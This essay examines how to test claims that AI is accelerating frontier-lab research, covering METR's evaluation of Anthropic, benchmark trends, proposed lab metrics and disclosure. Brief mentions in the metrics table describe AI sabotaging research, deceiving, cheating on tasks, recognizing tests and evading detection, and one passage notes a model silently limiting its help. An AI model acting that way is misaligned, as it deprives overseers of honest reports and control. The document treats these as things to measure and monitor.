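
METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, since someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to avoid annoying a future employer, even if they later turn down the offer. Conflicts like this will be hard to avoid, because the people best able to assess a lab's research are also the people labs want to hire.

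METR's funding seems to be a smaller problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, or donations made at those employees' direction. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, provided as tokens. Anthropic supplied tokens for this assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyze data. Anthropic's models therefore probably did some of the analysis of Anthropic's progress. That is a little awkward, but METR could repeat the work with another company's model.

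METR can't easily replace its access to internal data. In its list of requirements for evaluators, Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organization that specializes in investigating labs from the inside needs the labs' permission to do its work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

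METR acknowledged in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the project. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. METR also said that deciding which redactions were relevant to its conclusions was subjective. The public version omits some interesting details that supported its main claims, without noting the omissions. The November promise to describe every important redaction depends on the same kind of judgment, since METR decides what is important.

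This dependence could push the estimate of Anthropic's pace in either direction. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been arguing since September that AI was advancing dangerously fast, so an evaluator who wanted to please him might have leaned toward a high number, while one who wanted to please the people responsible for the August risk report might have leaned toward a low one. It is easier to see how dependence could affect which questions METR asks and how hard it argues over redactions. For instance, METR never asked to run the unreleased models. It may have had good reasons, such as lack of time, but readers can't easily judge which requests METR avoided because it expected a refusal.

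There is also evidence that METR is independent. Shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report had understated the acceleration, that the company might already have crossed its own threshold, and that redactions forced readers to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". In May, METR had written that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

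METR's finding of a doubling seems to have surprised its team, which makes it somewhat less likely to reflect what they already believed. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

There is good reason to trust METR to describe honestly what it saw. Its interpretation is harder to trust, and its estimate of AI's share depends more on interpretation than on any single measurement. METR's team didn't fully agree about the pace, and Anthropic's researchers, who had at least as much information, didn't agree about the cause. An estimate of 80% from a small group of careful people is some evidence, but a different group might have said 50%.

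A second group of evaluators could help show how much the 80% depends on who is looking at the data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For now, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work without the company's permission. But Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic could show the same evidence to another qualified team, ask for an estimate before sharing METR's reasoning, and let both groups publish their numbers, which would reveal almost nothing new to competitors.

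## What data would test a claim of accelerating progress

A second team of evaluators could only study the data that Anthropic has already collected. A lab can rerun an old model to fill in a missing test score, but it can't find out later how fast its researchers would have worked without AI. So what labs measure now matters, as well as what they release. Outsiders have measured a good deal without the labs' help, but only labs can supply some figures.

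### What outsiders can already measure

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in public benchmark results. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Three measures had sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast.

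The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

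Public data therefore support the claim that models have been improving faster, at least on tasks whose results can be checked. But the speedup began in 2024, and nostalgebraist pointed out that coding agents weren't yet good enough then to have caused it.

*METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year (doubling about every 7.6 months) before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of labs' compute spending that they can no longer multiply the amount quickly. If this is right, some of the recent acceleration is temporary and has little to do with AI researchers.

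This measure is nearing its upper limit. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or almost ten months of progress at the recent rate. That range is too wide to show whether the model arrived earlier or later than the trend predicts.

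Another approach is to count discoveries instead of testing models. For METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush had AI agents collect public records of discoveries in several fields, then looked for a change in the trend around January 2026. Security flaws showed the sharpest change. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 recorded vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026. But one security firm counted only 10% more flaws exploited by attackers in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all recorded flaws rose 45%. A raw count of discoveries can therefore exaggerate how much has changed in practice.

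In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, but AI had solved only three problems from the established lists. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to a much longer list of problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, appear to be clearly accelerating, but METR found it hard to construct a reliable historical baseline.

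The optimization part of the August study is the most relevant, because improving algorithms is close to what AI researchers do. METR followed seven problems and found no clear acceleration in any. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Participants credited AI in five contributions, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. Progress has been steady since September 2025, and METR says unreported AI use might explain some of it.

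METR found this puzzling, since people had reported easy successes with AI on such problems. Perhaps people have spent less on optimization than on finding security flaws, or perhaps optimization is harder for models. Labs may also be keeping discoveries to themselves, though they do announce some. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one calculation inside Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Outsiders can't tell whether such results are typical or are the few that a lab was willing to share. So the August study is evidence against a general acceleration in public algorithm research, but it provides little evidence about research inside the labs.

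### Disagreement over Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is the best test so far of whether outsiders can recognize a change of pace when it happens. According to the model's system card, progress on Anthropic's own capability index had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it started with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

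Todd noted that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index were in line with the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader then pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two indexes weren't independent evidence.

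Todd considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute. The model's price, about five times higher, seemed to support this. Third, models might have learned general skills that make each further gain on long tasks easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple their pace. Todd found the first two most plausible, because the likely gain in researcher productivity was too small to explain the jump.

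Analysts also disagreed about Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills, which drew the most attention. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance at turning known flaws into working attacks. *How good is Mythos?* found that the model's score on a Microsoft test of cyber skills was almost exactly on the existing trend. The two analyses may have measured different skills. But with only one new model, anyone can find a benchmark to support either conclusion.

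Todd listed evidence that would settle within three months whether AI progress was accelerating. The list included whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, whether Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, and whether anyone produced better estimates of researcher uplift. It also included compute prices, which had risen about 30% in four months after years of falling, as one might expect if AI workers were becoming more valuable.

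### What public releases miss

Public trends can lag behind a lab's progress by weeks. METR (2026) recorded on September 23 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but the public could not read this until November 9. For almost seven weeks, Anthropic and METR knew about an advance that was missing from every public trend.

A change in how often a lab releases models can also look like a change in its rate of progress. Suppose a lab improves steadily but releases a model only once a year. Its best public model is then, on average, six months behind its latest internal work. If the lab switches to a release every two months, the average delay falls to one month. Because of that five-month drop, its public models show 17 months of progress in the year of the switch, an apparent acceleration of 1.4 times. As one check against this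 problem, Epoch AI drew straight lines between releases, and its main conclusions held up.

Public versions of a model can also be worse than internal ones at AI research. METR's August study quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which says the company added measures to limit the model's help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems. At first, the model applied these limits without telling the user. Anthropic has a good reason to limit the public model if it fears what others might build, but an outsider who tests that model on AI research will underestimate what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the internal version.

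### Fourteen metrics for automated research

The most systematic list of things to measure is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), by a group led by researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance. The paper proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

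Labs would have to collect nearly all of this data themselves. The last column shows whom Chan and colleagues ask to start work on each metric. They prioritize neglected metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness | Who should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of research skill | Scores on tasks such as reproducing a paper or choosing between research ideas | Real research is messier, and models soon saturate the tests | Labs |
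| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Which kind of team does research tasks best | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are | Labs |
| 3. Sabotage drills | How often a lab's monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted | Not a priority |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as deception or cheating on tasks | Models increasingly recognize tests | Not a priority |
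| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score | Doesn't show the cause of the fall | Not a priority |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Self-reports may not match output | Labs; third parties to design them |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's role | Labs, governments; third parties to design surveys |
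| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, designing experiments or checking AI's work | Time spent isn't output | Labs; third parties to build the software |
| 9. Reviews of past oversight | The share of AI's work with defects, and when people found them | Some defects never come to light | Labs |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | AI may evade detection | Labs, governments |
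| 11. Research staff | Headcount by team, and how widely performance varies | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy | Labs, third parties |
| 12. Use of compute | How much goes to training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Labs may define the categories differently | Labs, governments, third parties |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Also rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips | Labs, governments |
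| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules | Labs |

Labs would use these metrics to check whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, whether people can still oversee the work, and how much of it has been automated. Governments would set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Third parties such as nonprofits could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, though much less precisely than the labs could.

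Only some of the metrics help test a claim of accelerating progress. Compute efficiency measures progress itself, while figures on staff and compute help rule out other causes. Trials, surveys and time records help estimate researcher uplift. Sabotage drills, subversion incidents and permission lists are about danger, so they matter most for the claim that catastrophe is closer.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that progress may be far from proportional to automation. Suppose AI does 90% of a research job instantly, while people take as long as ever over the other 10%. By Amdahl's law, the job goes 10 times as fast. If AI's share rises to 95%, the job goes 20 times as fast. A measure of automation would rise by only five points while the speed of the work doubled. When most of the work is already automated, a small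 change in the metrics could therefore accompany a very large change in pace.

Headcount can mislead for a related reason. As long as progress is limited by something only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, a lab may hire more people while AI takes over everything else. On this point, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, by Helen Toner and colleagues. They also recommend the report as a guide to where experts agree and disagree about automated AI research.

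The paper also warns that labs could understate automation to avoid government intervention. Outside organizations could reduce this risk by running the staff surveys themselves and asking the same questions at every lab.

### What METR asks labs for

METR has had to rely less on its own tests of models and more on information from labs. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and factors relevant to controlling it, and let METR interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR also had ten working days of access to the model and used its own tests to supplement this information.

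Having 212 scores helps because models saturate different tests at different times. An analyst can drop the saturated tests to see whether the trend changes, and can check whether the gains come from a few tests that resemble the training data. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and some tests exaggerate practical ability even when a lab runs them honestly. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular benchmark's automated checks.

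In September, METR (2026) set out two claims about Claude Opus 5.5 to assess. The first was that using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and the second was that AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the finished model help assess the first claim, which is a prediction. Assessing the second requires records from the development period, such as how fast staff were working and which older models they were using. If a lab publishes evidence on only one of these claims, readers can easily think it has addressed both.

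METR also asks for information that helps it decide whether to believe a test result. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, using information requested from the companies. METR would then combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Company-level assessments are well suited to testing claims of acceleration, because the pace of progress is a property of the company rather than of any single model.

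A lab that calls a model "on trend" should say when the trend began and how steep it is, just as a lab that says progress is "twice as fast" should give a baseline. METR described Mythos 5 as a "roughly on-trend" advance, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends. METR then reported in November that the pace had about doubled. These statements are consistent if the trend had already become steeper, since progress that keeps accelerating at the same rate is also on trend.

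### Two labs with the same doubled pace

Even perfect measurements of capability wouldn't show what caused an acceleration. The following hypothetical example shows which data would distinguish AI's contribution from the effects of bigger training runs, more experiments, more staff or a few unusually good ideas.

Lab C's progress is accelerating because of compute, and Lab A's because of AI. Until last year, both labs doubled their training compute every year and made their algorithms four times as efficient. Their effective compute therefore grew 2 × 4 = 8-fold a year, which raised their models' scores on a capability index by 10 points a year. Both labs now gain 20 points a year, so their effective compute must be growing 8 × 8 = 64-fold a year.

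Redwood's formula for the speed of research, by Ryan Greenblatt, also has a term for compute. If *L* is research labor and *E* is compute for experiments, each as a multiple of what it would have been on the old trend, then

speed of algorithmic progress = *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

At Lab C, researchers are no more productive than before, but they have 4.7 times as much compute for experiments. Since 4.7^0.45 is about 2, algorithms improve twice as fast, which means 16-fold a year (4²) instead of fourfold. Lab C's training compute also now grows fourfold a year instead of twofold, so the combined gain from algorithms and training compute is 64-fold a year (4 × 16).

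At Lab A, compute still doubles every year, as it did before, but AI makes each researcher 5.3 times as effective. Since 5.3^0.55 is about 2.5, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which raises their yearly gain from 4-fold to 4^2.5 = 32-fold. The combined gain from compute and algorithms is then 2 × 32 = 64-fold a year.

| Data series | Lab C (compute) | Lab A (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 20 points a year | 20 points a year |
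| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Research staff | Old trend | Old trend |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 16-fold a year | 32-fold a year |
| Training compute | 4-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
| Compute for experiments | 4.7 times the old trend | Old trend |
| Researcher uplift in a controlled trial | None | 5.3 times |

An outsider who saw only the first two rows, the kind of figures labs like to publish, couldn't tell the labs apart. Efficiency figures wouldn't help either, because running more experiments also leads to better methods, so both labs' algorithms are improving much faster than before. The compute figures and the trial do distinguish the labs. Headcount is also needed, because if Lab A had instead hired 5.3 times as many equally good researchers, only its headcount and the trial would look different. If a lab had sped up because of a single excellent idea, none of the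 inputs would have changed, and its pace should drop back once the idea was used up.

The effects of AI and compute are harder to separate in real labs, which add both at once. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, since untested ideas are worth little. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, well below METR's 80%. METR's published conclusion that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration concerns training compute, so it doesn't by itself rule out growth in compute for experiments as a cause.

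At a third hypothetical lab, AI makes researchers 2.5 times as effective, and compute for experiments also rises to 2.5 times its old trend. Greenblatt's formula gives 2.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 2.5, the same speed of algorithmic progress as at Lab A, so this lab's overall pace has doubled too. It needed an uplift of only 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026. Extra compute could therefore explain how Anthropic doubled its pace with a fairly modest uplift.

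How much of the third lab's acceleration comes from AI depends on how one defines that share. With AI but no extra compute, the lab's pace would have been 1.44 times the old one, so AI alone provides 44% of the gain. With the extra compute but no AI, the pace would have been 1.34 times the old one, so removing AI would remove 66% of the gain. And if the lab bought the compute only because AI gave it so many more ideas to test, AI is indirectly responsible for the whole gain. An estimate such as 80% means little unless the person giving it explains which of these they are estimating.

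The answer also affects policy. Tadepalli thinks the result favors regulating research compute, because a lab without compute can't test the ideas its AI produces. To know whether AI prompted the extra spending, an evaluator would need the dates of the lab's chip orders and the reasons it recorded for them. If the lab ordered the chips before its models were any good at research, AI probably wasn't the reason.

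### Trials, forecasts and negative results

Researcher uplift was the most informative row for Lab A, but it is the hardest to measure. Kwa guesses that overall research would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5, and therefore wants labs to measure their code output with something better than line counts and relate it to research. Trials are the obvious way to measure uplift, but developers have become unwilling to work without AI, which spoiled METR's attempt to repeat its 2025 trial.

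METR has since run a pilot in which no one had to give up AI. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. A trial like this measures how much the newer model adds, which is what matters for a claim that research is speeding up. Labs could run one for each new model and multiply the results. If one model makes people 1.5 times as productive as its predecessor did, and the next makes them 1.4 times as productive again, the total gain is 2.1 times. But errors would multiply too, and AI does best on tasks with a clear score, like this one.

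Records of everyday use would be easier to obtain. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on how much time AI could have saved them. A lab has far more transcripts. METR warns that such evidence is subject to selection bias, because people choose when to use AI, but considers even surveys a useful complement to other evidence.

A forecast can test whether a lab understands its own acceleration. If Anthropic believes that AI is now the main cause, it should be able to predict how much faster its next model will arrive and say what result would prove it wrong. The forecast's terms have to be defined exactly. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The organizers defined acceleration as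 faster growth in effective compute over a two-year period, but still found signs that some participants had understood it differently.

Readers might mistake three times the pace of progress for three times as much growth. If effective compute normally grows 8-fold a year, it grows 64-fold in two years. At three times that pace, it would grow as much in two years as it normally does in six, or about 262,000-fold. Three times as much growth would be only 3 × 64 = 192-fold, which is about 1.26 times the normal pace.

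Labs also need to report the studies that found no acceleration. Suppose a lab tries ten ways of measuring its acceleration, and each has an independent 10% chance of showing a doubling by luck. The chance that at least one shows a doubling is about 65%, and a reader who sees only that result will be misled. Medical researchers address the same problem by registering trials before starting them. A lab could give evaluators a similar list of every internal study of its pace of progress, including the ones it abandoned.

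### What a lab should disclose

The table lists these items. The last column names who has proposed or tried each kind of measurement. "Synthesis" marks an item, or part of one, that combines ideas from several sources and doesn't come from a single published proposal. The choice of audience is also a synthesis, except where Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments.

| Item | Claim it tests | Definition and baseline needed | How it could mislead | Audience | Origin |
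|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of internal deployment | Models improve faster | The day most research staff could first use each model, going back at least two years | Some staff may have had earlier versions for weeks | Public | Synthesis |
| Unsaturated test scores | Models improve faster | Same tests and settings for every major model, released or not; a stated baseline period | The lab may tune newer models more heavily for the tests | Public for a composite; evaluators for each test | Chan and colleagues; METR |
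| Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods are speeding up progress | Compute needed to reach a fixed score, compared year by year | Also rises when a lab runs more experiments | Public for the total; evaluators for the breakdown | Chan and colleagues |
| Compute series | AI, not compute, caused the change | Separate figures for training, experiments and internal AI use, from before the change | Moving work between categories can look like growth | Public for growth rates; government for amounts | Chan and colleagues; synthesis for public growth rates |
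| Headcount series | AI, not hiring, caused the change | Research staff by team, without sales and product staff | Ignores differences in skill | Public for growth rates; evaluators for teams | Chan and colleagues |
| Controlled trials | Researchers get more done | Real research tasks, assigned at random with and without AI, or with a new and an old model | People hold back tasks they want AI for | Public for results; evaluators for the tasks | Chan and colleagues; METR |
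| Researchers' time | AI does more of the work | Share of time spent coding, designing experiments and checking AI's work, with an estimate from before AI | More checking may mean more AI work or worse AI work | Public for averages | Chan and colleagues |
| Forecasts stated in advance | The lab knows why progress sped up | A number and a date, fixed before training starts | The lab can choose an easy target | Evaluators at once; public when the date passes | Synthesis; METR tried it with outside experts |
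| Negative results | Every claim about speed | A list of all studies begun, with their outcomes | The lab can leave an unwelcome study unfinished | Evaluators for the list; public for outcomes | Synthesis |
| AI's role in major decisions, and subversion incidents | Catastrophe is closer | A fixed list of decisions and a fixed definition of an incident | Better detection looks like more incidents | Government | Chan and colleagues |

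Labs could start by publishing the growth rates of their compute and headcount, and the dates they gave staff access to each model. This would take little extra work, because they already have this information.

Trials that compare researchers working with and without AI are more urgent, even though they are more expensive. Researchers who remember working without AI are becoming less practiced at it, and new ones may never have done it. A lab that waits another year to run a trial may no longer have researchers who can work well enough without AI to provide a fair comparison.
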